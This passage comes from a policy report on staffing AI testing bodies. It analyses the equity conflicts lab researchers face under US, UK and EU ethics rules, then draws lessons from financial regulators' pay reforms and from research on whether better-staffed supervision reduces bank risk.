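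A former employee with 10,000 vested shares held $883,000 of stock at the November 20 closing price of $88.30. Under those terms, they could sell 1,000 shares immediately and 3,500 more in early 2027. The remaining 5,500, worth about $486,000, would stay locked up for longer. Somebody who joined the US testing centre in January would therefore have a conflict of interest for part of 2027, even if they wanted to sell. The price could also fall before they were able to. The shares lost 9% between their first close and November 20, and MarketWatch argues that the steady release of more shares could push the price lower.

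But the listing should also make it easier for some people to leave. An early employee who sells $2 million of vested shares could cover the gap between a $430,000 lab salary and the federal pay ceiling for more than eight years, before tax. Recent recruits have few vested shares to sell and many unvested ones to lose, so the listing helps them much less.

### When shares become a conflict under US law

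A former Anthropic researcher who joins the US testing centre can legally own 5,000 vested shares, worth $441,500 at the November 20 price. But a criminal statute, 18 USC 208, forbids executive branch employees to take a personal and substantial part in a "particular matter" that would affect their financial interests. The maximum sentence is a year in prison, or five years for a wilful violation. The interests of a spouse or a child under 18 count as the employee's own, so a tester married to an OpenAI engineer may have a conflict without owning any shares.

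Testing an Anthropic model is clearly a particular matter, and so is writing a rule aimed at a small, identifiable group, such as the companies that train frontier models. A broad policy that affects many industries usually isn't. The researcher could therefore help with general advice on computer security but would have to stay out of much of the testing centre's work.

Small holdings are exempt if the company's shares trade publicly. The long-standing limit is $15,000 when the company is a party to the matter, enough for 169 Anthropic shares at $88.30 each. For matters that affect a whole industry, the limit is $25,000 in one company and $50,000 across all the companies affected. Shares in a private company don't qualify, so before the listing even one Anthropic share could be a conflict of interest.

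A researcher with 5,000 Anthropic shares has three ways to comply. One is recusal, which means working only on matters that can't affect the shares. A tester might then examine only other developers' models, but the labs compete, and a damaging report on OpenAI's newest model could help Anthropic. An ethics officer may therefore want the recusal to cover Anthropic's competitors too.

A waiver lets the employee take part despite the interest. The official responsible for the appointment must first decide in writing that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the employee's work. This would be hard to justify for somebody with $441,500 in Anthropic shares whose job is to test Anthropic's models. But the decision is a judgement, and political leaders can be generous with waivers. In 2025, the White House gave one to David Sacks, its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who had interests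 in AI companies through a venture capital firm.

Divestiture removes the financial conflict, but the researcher may still have to wait before working on Anthropic. A separate federal ethics rule normally keeps new employees out of matters involving a recent former employer for one year if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. The agency can authorise an exception. Without one, the testing centre would have to wait a year before the researcher could work on the lab they know best, which could be half of a two-year tour of duty.

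### Tax relief on a forced sale

Selling a large holding can bring a large tax bill, but section 1043 of the tax code lets federal employees put it off. The employee first asks the Office of Government Ethics for a certificate of divestiture. After selling, they have 60 days to reinvest the money in US government bonds or an approved diversified fund, and they pay tax on the original gain only when they sell the new investment.

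How much Section 1043 helps depends on how the employee got the shares. Suppose an employee exercised 5,000 options at $2.91 when the shares were worth little more than that. Selling the shares for $441,500 would bring a gain of about $427,000. At the top federal rate of 23.8%, the tax would be about $102,000, all of which Section 1043 could defer.

A colleague has 5,000 shares from restricted stock units that vested the day before the sale. The $441,500 is taxed as wages, and the sale itself produces hardly any gain to defer. The income tax that people usually owe when they exercise ordinary employee options can't be deferred either.

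The certificate must be issued before the sale, and only someone already in government can use it, so a recruit who sells everything before the first day gets no relief. Temporary advisers who serve as special government employees, for up to 130 days a year, are also excluded.

### Can a lab pay someone who is about to enter government?

A lab or charity generally can't top up a federal salary. Another criminal statute, 18 USC 209, bars executive branch employees from receiving outside pay for their government work, and bars anyone else from providing it. Unpaid officials and special government employees are exempt, and there is a separate exception for the temporary assignments from universities and nonprofits. The statute also lets employees stay in a former employer's genuine pension or stock bonus plan.

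In the early 1980s, Boeing gave lump sums to five employees who were leaving for lower-paid jobs in the executive branch. The payments totaled nearly half a million dollars and were meant to offset what the employees expected to lose. They received the money before they started their government jobs. The government sued to recover it, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Crandon v. United States* (1990). The Court ruled for Boeing and its former employees because section 209 applies only to someone who is a government employee when the payment is made.

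A lab could therefore vest the $1.25 million in the earlier example the day before a researcher joins the testing centre. If it paid the same sum in instalments during the researcher's government service, both the lab and the researcher could be committing a crime. The Court's reasoning depended on when the payment was made, so a foundation could apparently also pay a researcher before their government service begins.

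Later ethics rules made these payments less useful. If a former employer pays someone more than $10,000 outside its established pay and benefits programme after learning that they may enter government, the recipient is barred for two years from matters in which that employer is a party. A one-off payment of this kind from Anthropic would therefore keep a tester from working on Anthropic's models for a whole tour of duty, unless the agency waived the rule. The ban wouldn't apply if Anthropic had a standing policy of early vesting for anyone who entered public service.

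### Britain, the EU and nonprofits

Britain gives managers more discretion. The Civil Service Management Code lets civil servants invest freely unless their work calls for restrictions. They must declare relevant shareholdings, follow instructions about keeping or selling them, and stay out of decisions that could affect their value. Breaches are normally a disciplinary matter. AISI can therefore fit the restrictions to the job, so a researcher who studies general methods may be able to keep shares that someone testing unreleased models would have to sell. However, Britain has no close equivalent of section 1043, so anyone who sells shares at a large gain could owe capital gains tax of up to 24% straight away.

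The EU's staff rules, which also cover the AI Office's contract agents, are stricter about ownership. Staff may not keep an interest in a company under their institution's authority if its nature or size might impair their independence. The AI Office enforces the AI Act against the labs, so it would probably tell a recruit with $441,500 in Anthropic shares to sell them. The issue should come up before hiring, when the rules require the institution to examine candidates' interests.

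American nonprofits mostly write their own conflict-of-interest policies. Charities report on Form 990 whether they have a written policy, but federal tax law doesn't require one. A board could require new staff to sell their lab shares before they start, or let them keep the shares and work on other companies' models. Nonprofits have more freedom than a government agency, and sections 208 and 209 don't apply to their staff. But on a small team, even a few recusals can rule out a large share of the staff. If six of METR's 25 technical staff had to stay away from one lab, the other 19 would have to cover it.

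METR's ban on donations from lab employees doesn't cover its own staff's investments. The most useful policy for outsiders would be one they can check, such as a public statement that nobody who evaluates a company holds its shares.

Anthropic bars the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the company's board, from holding Anthropic stock directly. In its filing, Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", and the special shares that give the trust its votes carry no right to profits. The word "directly" presumably allows trustees to invest in a diversified fund that owns some Anthropic shares, which is a much smaller conflict.

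Anthropic has kept its trustees free of this conflict of interest, but some people with power over them have money at stake. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Many of them own shares worth millions of dollars. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the share sale to put more pressure on this structure.

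### Collin Burns and the US testing centre

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the US testing centre. He reportedly gave up Anthropic equity to take the job, which he held for four days.

Accounts of what happened differ. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the government hired a director and fired him within days. According to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), the Commerce Department said it selected Chris Fall, an official from Trump's first term, while Burns was still being onboarded. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. The department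 thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and didn't give the dispute as its reason.

The claim that Burns gave up equity is harder to confirm than his removal. Mitchell doesn't mention it, and Burns left so quickly that he may never have had to file the public financial disclosure that could settle it. The size of the holding and his reason for giving it up are also uncertain. He would have lost unvested shares by leaving Anthropic for any job, but if the shares were vested, he gave them up to avoid a conflict of interest, which would be a much more unusual sacrifice.

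Either way, the case is likely to make other lab researchers cautious. A researcher who resigns to take a government job can't count on getting unvested shares back if the offer collapses. Anyone who sold vested shares that spring would also have missed a large rise in their price by November. The job was insecure for others too. Burns's replacement resigned after a few months, according to ABC News, and by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

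The government could have reduced this risk at little expense by finishing its vetting and political approvals before asking Burns to leave Anthropic. It could also promise severance to recruits whose offers it withdraws, though that would require new rules and would replace only a small part of a large equity grant.

### Would early vesting, blind trusts or sale windows help?

Early vesting is the most direct way to deal with forfeiture. If Anthropic vested $1.25 million in shares early for each of 20 researchers a year who left for oversight bodies, the total would be $25 million, less than a day and a half of its employee costs in the third quarter of 2026. But a lab has little reason to help its best people leave to check its work, and it might help only those it expects to be friendly.

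The finance industry has already debated whether firms should let employees who enter government keep their unvested pay. In 2014, President Obama nominated Antonio Weiss, a banker at Lazard, to a senior Treasury post. Weiss stood to receive about $21 million in unvested pay because Lazard made an exception for people entering government. Critics such as Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the payment as a reward for sending bankers into public office, and Weiss withdrew from consideration. Defenders reply that the employee would have earned the money by staying, so the payment only removes a penalty for public service.

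Both arguments have some force. A lab could answer much of the criticism with a policy that automatically covers every qualifying job, including jobs at its harshest critics, and gives managers no say over who benefits. The policy should also vest the shares immediately. If the shares kept vesting after a researcher joined the testing centre, their stake in the company would grow for years.

A blind trust does little for a researcher whose wealth is mostly in one lab. An independent trustee manages the investments without telling the researcher what it buys or sells, but the researcher still knows which shares they put in. Under US ethics rules, those shares remain a conflict until the trustee reports that it has sold them or that they are worth less than $1,000. The trustee can't sell locked-up shares, and once they can be sold, the researcher could sell them without a trust and buy a diversified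 fund.

Special sale windows would help more. A lab could release departing staff from the lock-up if they were joining an oversight body, or buy back their shares at the market price. A private lab such as OpenAI could pay the price from its latest tender offer. The sale should happen before the new job begins, because an evaluator may discover a dangerous flaw in an unreleased model weeks before investors hear of it, and selling shares then could be insider trading.

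An early employee who expects the shares to triple will still see divestiture as expensive, even with no tax to pay, because none of these sales would compensate them for missing a later rise in the price. Recusal lets people keep their shares. It could work reasonably well for a junior researcher at AISI, who can test several other companies' models, but it would not work for the head of the US testing centre, who has to make decisions about every major lab.

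## How did financial regulators come to be paid more than other public servants?

Congress took America's banking regulators off the general federal pay scale in 1989, after hundreds of savings and loan associations failed. These agencies set their own salaries, compare them with one another's and mostly fund them with money from the firms they supervise. Congress later gave the same freedom to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. Its specialists could earn up to $289,400 in 2025, when the maximum on the general scale was $195,200.

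Congress never promised regulators the same pay as bankers. It asked only for comparable pay among the regulators themselves, which costs much less.

### The savings and loan crisis

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and lent most of the money as mortgages. More than a thousand of them failed between 1986 and 1995, costing taxpayers about $124 billion. Congress responded in 1989 with the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act (FIRREA), which abolished the thrifts' regulator and provided money to clean up the failures.

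A short section of this law let several regulators set their own salaries so that they could compete for qualified applicants, according to *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2001), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The section covered six agencies, including the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve had separate authority over its own pay.

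The six agencies had to tell one another and Congress what they paid, and to "seek to maintain comparability". Without that duty, they could have used their new freedom to outbid each other for the same bank examiners.

Congress gradually extended the arrangement. GAO's *Financial Regulators* (2007) lists a similar rule for the regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 1992, and rules for the SEC and the futures market regulator in 2002. The 2002 rules were one-way, so the SEC had to try to keep up with pay at the banking regulators, but not the reverse. In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress added the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and Office of Financial Research, as the amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Comparability in compensation schedules* shows.

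### How the agencies compare pay

The law doesn't define comparability, so each agency has chosen its own test. When GAO examined the system in 2007, most agencies hired consultants to compare salaries for similar jobs across the regulators. The FDIC aimed to keep its pay for each occupation and grade within 10% of the average at the six original agencies. The SEC had no fixed benchmark.

Suppose the six agencies pay an experienced examiner $150,000 on average. The FDIC would aim to pay $135,000 to $165,000. If a large bank doubled its offers to examiners, that target would stay the same until the other regulators raised their pay. Some of the surveys also covered private employers, so bank salaries could have some influence, but no agency had to match them.

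Between 1990 and 2006, only 16 to 97 employees a year moved from one financial regulator to another, out of a combined staff of roughly 15,000 to 20,000. GAO thought this might be a sign that the comparability rules were working, but its figures don't cover the years before FIRREA. Over the same period, 86% of the 15,627 employees who moved or resigned left the federal government altogether. Officials told GAO that their main competitors for staff were private employers.

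These agencies can afford higher salaries more easily because of how they raise money. The Comptroller's office charges fees to the banks it supervises, and the FDIC collects insurance premiums from banks. Neither has to ask Congress for its operating budget each year, so a raise for bank examiners doesn't compete with spending on schools or defence.

The SEC also collects fees, but it can spend only what Congress approves. In April 2002, its executive director told a Senate subcommittee that the agency would collect about $1.3 billion in the next fiscal year, over $750 million more than its budget would be even with higher salaries and new staff (McConnell (2002), in *Critical Resource and Staffing Issues Facing the SEC*).

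### The SEC's staffing crisis

More than 1,000 people, about a third of the SEC's staff, left between 1998 and 2000. SEC officials told GAO that their employees often earned 50% less than people in comparable private jobs and 18% to 39% less than staff at other financial regulators. In GAO's survey of the SEC's lawyers, accountants and examiners, 78% of those who had left said pay was a somewhat or very important reason. Limited opportunities for promotion came second, at 57%, but this was partly a complaint about pay too, since promotion was the main way to earn more.

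The gap with other regulators seems to have caused particular resentment. A second-year lawyer could earn at most $72,000 at the SEC but $97,800 at the FDIC, according to *Pay Parity Implementation*, the SEC's 2002 plan for raising salaries.

The SEC had already tried smaller measures. From 1992, it paid experienced lawyers and accountants about 10% extra. In 1994, the government introduced yearly raises for employees in expensive cities, but the lawyers and accountants receiving the extra pay weren't eligible, so their advantage soon shrank. AISI's technical allowance has shrunk in a similar way.

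The 2002 law let the SEC replace its whole pay scale. The agency estimated the cost at $76 million for the first full year, or about $25,000 for each of its roughly 3,000 employees. But the White House left this money out of its budget request, and McConnell warned that the SEC might have to cut about 700 jobs to pay for the raises itself.

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress raised the SEC's budget for the 2003 fiscal year by 39% to $716 million, which paid for the new salaries and more than 842 new posts, according to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2006). The SEC had needed this money as much as the legal power to set its own pay, and might not have received it without the scandals.

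### Did higher pay keep people at the SEC?

The SEC's turnover rate fell from 15% in 2000 to 7.5% in 2005, according to a later update to GAO's *SEC Operations* (2002). GAO credited the new pay scale, along with extra funding, faster hiring and other changes.

The yearly figures in the SEC's plan suggest that the pay scale deserves less of the credit:

| Fiscal year | SEC turnover | Government-wide turnover |
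| --- | --- | --- |
| 1999 | 13.7% | 7.1% |
| 2000 | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| 2001 | 8.5% | 6.4% |

The 2001 fiscal year ended in September, months before Congress changed the law. If these figures are comparable with GAO's 7.5% for 2005, about five sixths of the fall came before the reform. The SEC had brought back special pay rates in March 2001, which probably helped. The technology boom had also ended, so private employers were hiring fewer people.

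Higher pay may still have stopped turnover from rising again when the job market recovered. The SEC noted that turnover at the better-paid banking regulators was usually at or slightly below the government average. A 2004 GAO survey found SEC staff much happier with their pay, but the SEC still had trouble hiring accountants that year. Pay parity with other regulators probably helped the SEC keep its staff, though by less than the halving of turnover suggests.

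### How far private pay has pulled ahead

The SEC did not try to match Wall Street pay. Its departing senior lawyers were getting private offers of $185,000 to $250,000, but its plan stated that the agency could never pay as much as law and accounting firms, "nor should it". On this view, public service always involves some financial sacrifice.

That sacrifice grew after FIRREA, in which Congress tied the regulators' salaries to one another just before pay in finance rose well above pay in the rest of the economy. Thomas Philippon and Ariell Reshef (2012) found in *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* that until 1990, people in finance earned about the same as people with similar education in other industries. By 2006 they earned 50% more on average, and top executives in finance earned 250% more than executives elsewhere.

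Regulators still earn much more than most civil servants. The table compares yearly pay in Washington in 2025, using the general federal scale and the SEC's *Compensation Overview*. For staff who don't manage others, SEC grade 16 is roughly equivalent to the top general grade.

| Post | Lowest salary | Highest salary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General scale, grade 15 | About $168,000 | $195,200 |
| SEC, grade 16 | About $173,000 | $289,400 |
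| SEC, senior officer | $205,772 | $318,642 |

Salaries at the bottom of the two grades are almost the same, so the SEC's main advantage is that experienced people can keep getting raises. The difference could soon grow. President Trump plans to freeze most federal salaries in 2027, and dozens of unions have asked Congress for a raise of at least 3.8% instead, according to Federal News Network's *Unions urge Congress to reject Trump’s federal pay freeze* (2026).

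Private employers pay a good deal more than the SEC. In 2025, most of New York's largest law firms paid eighth-year lawyers $435,000 before bonuses, 1.5 times the maximum salary for SEC staff.

In 2001, Congress faced a pay gap about as large as today's gap in base salary between AISI and the London labs. Suppose an SEC lawyer earned $70,000. By the SEC officials' estimates, a similar private job paid about $140,000 and other regulators paid roughly $85,000 to $115,000. Matching the other regulators meant a raise of 22% to 64%. The table applies raises of that size to the AISI researcher in the earlier example, who earns $150,500.

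| Comparison | Private pay before the raise | Private pay after the raise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SEC, 2001 | 2.0 times as much | 1.2 to 1.6 times |
| AISI and a London lab, base salary | 2.2 times | 1.3 to 1.8 times |
| AISI and a London lab, including shares | 7.5 to 12.2 times | 4.6 to 10.0 times |

The SEC's figures are rough, and its officials gave them while asking for higher pay. Some bankers also earn far more than twice an SEC salary, but the SEC mostly hires lawyers, accountants and examiners, not traders. Even so, a reform like the SEC's could close most of AISI's gap in base salary, but would leave a very large gap in total pay.

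### Britain and Singapore

Britain's two main financial regulators also raise their own money and set their own salaries. The Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how financial firms treat customers, is a company that charges fees to the firms it regulates. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which checks that banks and insurers are financially sound, is part of the Bank of England and charges a levy. Their staff are not civil servants, so neither regulator needs an allowance like AISI's to pay more than civil service grades allow.

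Singapore compares public salaries with private ones more directly. Since 2012, its benchmark salary for a junior cabinet minister has been the median income of the 1,000 highest-earning citizens, minus 40% to reflect the ethos of public service. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which is both the central bank and the financial regulator, sets its staff's pay separately, taking financial industry salaries into account.

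A salary 40% below the London lab's base of $331,500 would be $198,900, only slightly more than AISI pays at its top technical level. If the benchmark also included shares at Anthropic's average, the same discount would put pay at about $679,000. A government that copied Singapore would therefore have to decide whether to count equity, and that decision would affect pay far more than the size of the discount would.

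### The audit regulator's pay cut

Salaries at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) rose far above those at its peer regulators. Congress created the board in 2002, after Enron's collapse, to inspect the firms that audit public companies. It is a private nonprofit outside the federal pay scale, and public companies and brokers pay most of its costs.

The chair of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) used to earn $672,676 and its other four board members $546,891 each, partly to attract people with private-sector experience in accounting and auditing, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). These salaries had not changed since 2009, so inflation had reduced their value by about a third. They were still more than double the official pay of the SEC's chair, who oversees the board.

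The PCAOB and the Federal Reserve are funded from outside the normal budget, but this did not keep their pay out of politics. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have given the PCAOB's work to the SEC and ended the fees that fund the PCAOB (Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB elimination plan flies into Byrd Rule wall in Senate* (2025)). The Senate's adviser on procedure ruled that the measure could not go through the special process that needs only a simple majority. Banking Dive reported that the same ruling blocked an attempt to cut salaries at the Federal Reserve.

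The PCAOB survived, but in December 2025 its board voted to cut the chair's pay by 52% and the other members' by 42% (Ho (2025), in *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*). The SEC approved the cuts in January. Its chair, Paul Atkins, who had voted against the PCAOB's budget in 2007 because of board members' salaries, said the cuts brought their pay closer to "the ethos of public service".

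The chair now earns about $323,000 and the other members about $317,000, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC approves PCAOB's 2026 budget with major cuts to spending* (2026). Both salaries are close to the maximum for the SEC's senior officers. The five pay cuts save about $1.3 million a year, only 3% of the $37.6 million that the PCAOB removed from its budget, but the large salaries had been easy for critics to attack.

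The cuts also lowered pay for other top staff and shrank the workforce, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025). The budget for 2027 is lower again, at $350 million, though the SEC still has to approve it (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

FIRREA's pay rules, by contrast, have survived for 37 years, and Congress has extended them several times. They cover thousands of fairly obscure employees, and ending them would take a new law, whereas the SEC could cut the PCAOB's salaries by refusing to approve its budget. The agencies can also defend their pay by pointing to what other regulators earn. The PCAOB's old salaries were easier to justify by comparison with accounting firms, but that argument stopped working once the SEC had a chair who rejected it.

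It is too early to tell whether the PCAOB will find it harder to recruit. Kyle Hauptman filled one board seat in August 2026 (Hagy (2026), in *PCAOB swears in board member Kyle Hauptman*). But he came from the federal credit union regulator, so his appointment is weak evidence of whether a senior partner at an accounting firm would take the job at the new salary.

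## Does paying financial regulators more improve supervision?

Higher pay probably helps financial regulators keep experienced staff, but nobody has shown that it makes banks safer. The best evidence is about staff numbers. In 1983, most of the people who supervised thrifts in five US states quit at once, and the thrifts there took more risks and became more likely to fail. But having enough staff doesn't guarantee good supervision. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's supervisors had found many of its weaknesses but didn't make the bank fix them in time.

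### From pay to safer banks

Higher pay for regulators can make banks safer only if it attracts better people or keeps good ones longer. Those people must then supervise more closely than others would have, and the closer supervision must change what banks do.

| Step | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Higher pay attracts better recruits | The Mexican recruitment experiment, which was not about regulators |
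| Higher pay keeps staff longer | Lower turnover at the SEC, though most of the fall came before the raises |
| Better or longer-serving staff supervise more closely | Little direct evidence |
| Closer supervision reduces risk and failures | Strong evidence from banks and thrifts |

No study seems to follow all of these steps. One difficulty is that Congress has tended to raise regulators' pay after a crisis, when it was also making many other changes. The 1989 pay reform came with an overhaul of thrift regulation, so a later fall in failures would be weak evidence that higher salaries helped. A convincing test would raise pay at randomly chosen field offices and compare the banks they supervise with those supervised by other offices.

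### Why the best regulators leave in good times

*The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* (Bond and Glode, 2014) presents a mathematical model of how people choose between banking and regulation. The model assumes that some workers are more skilled than others, that skill is equally useful in both jobs, and that everyone gets the same personal satisfaction from public service.

The table shows the idea with invented figures. A skilled worker succeeds at 80% of tasks and a less skilled one at 40%. Pay is proportional to success. For complete success, the regulator pays $400,000 a year, while banks pay $450,000 in a normal year and $500,000 in a boom. Both workers value public service at $60,000 a year.

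| | Less skilled worker | Skilled worker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator, including the value of public service | $220,000 | $380,000 |
| Bank in a normal year | $180,000 | $360,000 |
| Bank in a boom | $200,000 | $400,000 |

Both workers prefer the regulator in a normal year. In a boom, the skilled worker leaves for the bank and the less skilled one stays, because a worker who succeeds twice as often gains twice as much from the bank's higher rate. In Bond and Glode's full model, booms leave fewer and less skilled regulators to watch more bankers, and misconduct rises.

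Surprisingly, in the model it is efficient for banks to hire the most skilled people and for regulators to hire people of ordinary ability. Roughly, this is because satisfaction from public service doesn't depend on skill, so a regulator gets more for its budget by hiring extra people of ordinary ability than by outbidding banks for the best. This assumes that two average examiners can do the work of one excellent examiner, which is more plausible for checking loan files than for finding a dangerous ability in a new AI model.

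Data on regulators' careers fit the prediction about booms. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators. Moves into private jobs increased when the economy was strong and fell by about 1.35 percentage points around recessions between 1988 and 2006. People with more education left regulation sooner.

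Of those who became regulators in 1988, 88% stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Retention got worse after Congress let the banking regulators set their own pay. That doesn't prove the reform failed, because pay in private finance rose so much over the same period. The CV data may also exaggerate the change, since people can leave a short job from the 1980s off a CV they post in 2013. But the agencies still lost staff even though they could pay more than the rest of the government.

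### Do regulators go easy on future employers?

The prospect of a better-paid job may also change how regulators behave before they leave. Critics of the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and the firms they regulate, fear that regulators go easy on firms that might hire them. If they do, higher pay could improve supervision even without new hires, because staff would have less to gain from pleasing the industry.

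The prospect of a job in industry could instead make ambitious regulators stricter, because firms may want to hire people who know the rules and have shown they can use them. If so, a raise that made these regulators less interested in leaving might make them slightly less strict.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested these ideas on 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

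Lawyers who left for firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher on all three measures. Compared with the cases of lawyers who joined a firm of middling specialisation, the cases of those who joined one at the 75th percentile had 28% higher damages, and criminal proceedings and charges against chief executives were each about 7% more likely. The pattern was weaker on some measures for lawyers based in Washington and for those who joined firms with many former SEC staff, which suggests that connections matter too.

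The study covers only cases that the SEC brought, so it would miss a lawyer who favoured a future employer by dropping an investigation early. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, raised a similar objection in The New York Times, pointing to contacts between current and former SEC staff that take place long before any litigation.

Lucca and colleagues also found little sign of leniency. If regulators were trading leniency for jobs, more of them should have moved to private jobs when and where enforcement was weak, but more moved when and where it was most intense. They called this test "admittedly naïve", since it can't detect favours to particular banks.

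*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) studied 994 listed financial firms, 31% of which had a former regulator on the board or in senior management, according to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*. On the day a firm announced such a hire, its shares rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry (Shive and Forster). In the following quarter, its measured risk fell and it did more to manage risk. Firms therefore seem to be buying real expertise, although some may hire a former regulator because they have already decided to be more careful. In both cases, the regulatory agency loses that person's expertise.

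*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) provides the best evidence of leniency, using pay records for 22 million federal employees. Senior officials may not contact their former agency on behalf of a new employer for one year after leaving. The rule applies only to people whose base salary reaches a threshold ($172,400 in 2021), so officials who want to stay attractive to industry have a reason to keep their salary just below it.

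Salaries at 33 agencies, including the SEC and the FDIC, cluster just below the threshold above which federal employees face restrictions on their next job. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that 49% of regulators at these agencies stay below it to avoid the restrictions, giving up about $6,400 a year. The SEC was exempt until 2013. After the rule took effect there, SEC lawyers paid above the threshold brought more enforcement actions, presumably because they had less to gain from pleasing a future employer.

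This study has an advantage over the others because it tracks how people still in government respond to a change in the rules. Comparing people who leave with people who stay can't easily separate the effect of a future job from differences in ambition or ability. The estimated effects of policy are still small. In the study's model, extending the restriction from one year to two would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of recruits by 0.13%.

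Joseph Kalmenovitz found the opposite in a study with Duchin and Wang, in which senior regulators who move between government and industry enforced rules more strictly than those who don't. Both results could be true if ambitious people are stricter in general but somewhat more lenient when an industry job is within easy reach. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) described the research on the SEC as inconclusive, and later work has not settled the matter. A government therefore can't assume that raising pay will make its regulators tougher.

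Lucca and colleagues also warned that restricting regulators' moves to industry jobs might make it even harder to attract and keep the best people, according to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*.

### What happened when the supervisors left

The evidence that supervision itself matters is much stronger, and it comes from an office move. In the early 1980s, 12 regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised America's thrifts. The one in Little Rock, Arkansas, covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. Texas had wanted the office since the 1950s, but Arkansas's members of Congress blocked the move until their influence declined. The office moved to Dallas in September 1983, only a few months after getting approval.

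*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) uses this move as a natural experiment, an event that changes one thing for some people or firms but not others. The timetable was short and the relocation packages were poor, so 37 of the supervision division's 48 employees resigned. Most of the 11 who remained were clerical staff, and two field supervisors were left to cover almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles.

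A separate group of federal examiners in the district checked whether a thrift's accounts followed the rules, while supervisors judged the quality of its loans and pressed its board to correct problems. The move disrupted both jobs. Examinations per thrift fell by 28%, and many of the rest lasted less than a day. A government order to cut staff also slowed the hiring of replacements, and the district had about twice the usual proportion of trainee examiners.

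Kandrac and Schlusche compared the change at federally chartered thrifts in the district with the change at similar thrifts elsewhere that followed the same rules. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected all thrifts equally, such as a national change in interest rates. After the supervisors left, risky property investments in the district rose, on average, by about 3.5 percentage points of assets more than elsewhere. By the end of 1985, the difference was over seven points.

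That was a lot of extra risk for thrifts, whose regulatory capital averaged only about 3.5% of assets by the mid-1980s. At that average, a thrift with $100 million in assets would have had $3.5 million in capital to absorb losses. The seven-point difference would have meant an extra $7 million in risky investments, and losing half of that would have wiped out the thrift's capital.

The district's thrifts also grew 15% to 21% faster than others. Their reported capital improved slightly, but only because they used more accounting devices such as deferred losses. Excluding these, their capital fell by about one percentage point of assets compared with thrifts elsewhere.

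The Texas oil and property boom does not seem to explain the increase in risk-taking. Leaving Texas out hardly changed the results, and thrifts in Arkansas took on more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, although oil mattered little in either state. Commercial banks in the same district, which had different regulators, showed no comparable increase.

In early 1986, the other 11 regional banks lent 250 supervisors and examiners for a six-week inspection campaign. Examinations rose to more than three times the 1985 level, and staff sent over 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department. The thrifts' extra risk stopped growing.

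Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervision raised the odds of failure by 30%. If 26% of the district's thrifts would normally fail, that raises the figure to about 31%. They attribute roughly 24 extra failures to the change, at a cost of $5.4 billion to the government's deposit insurance fund. These estimates are less certain than the study's findings on risk, because Kandrac and Schlusche calculated how much risky investments raised the chance of failure in other districts and applied that to the extra risk in this one.

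Failures in the district also cost about 30 percentage points more, as a share of the thrift's assets, than failures elsewhere. Failed thrifts there were about three times as likely to have been short of capital a year before they closed, so the regulator was apparently slower to shut them.

### Is this evidence about pay or about staff numbers?

The Little Rock supervisors left because they would have had to move to another state quickly and with little help, not to take better-paid jobs at thrifts. More money might well have kept some of them. A payment of $200,000 to each of the 37 would have cost $7.4 million, about 0.14% of the estimated $5.4 billion loss. But that would have been compensation for moving, not a salary to match the private sector.

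The 1986 campaign suggests that the number of supervisors matters too. The visiting staff had no local knowledge of the thrifts they inspected, yet the district's extra risk-taking stopped when they arrived. Skill still mattered, in that the visitors already knew how to supervise thrifts. Before the move, the Little Rock bank's president, Joseph Settle, had warned that supervisors' skills were "not routinely available in any job market".

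The experiment also measured the effect of losing nearly all regulatory staff, so it can't show how much safer a bank becomes when a raise reduces the regulator's yearly staff turnover from, say, 12% to 9%.

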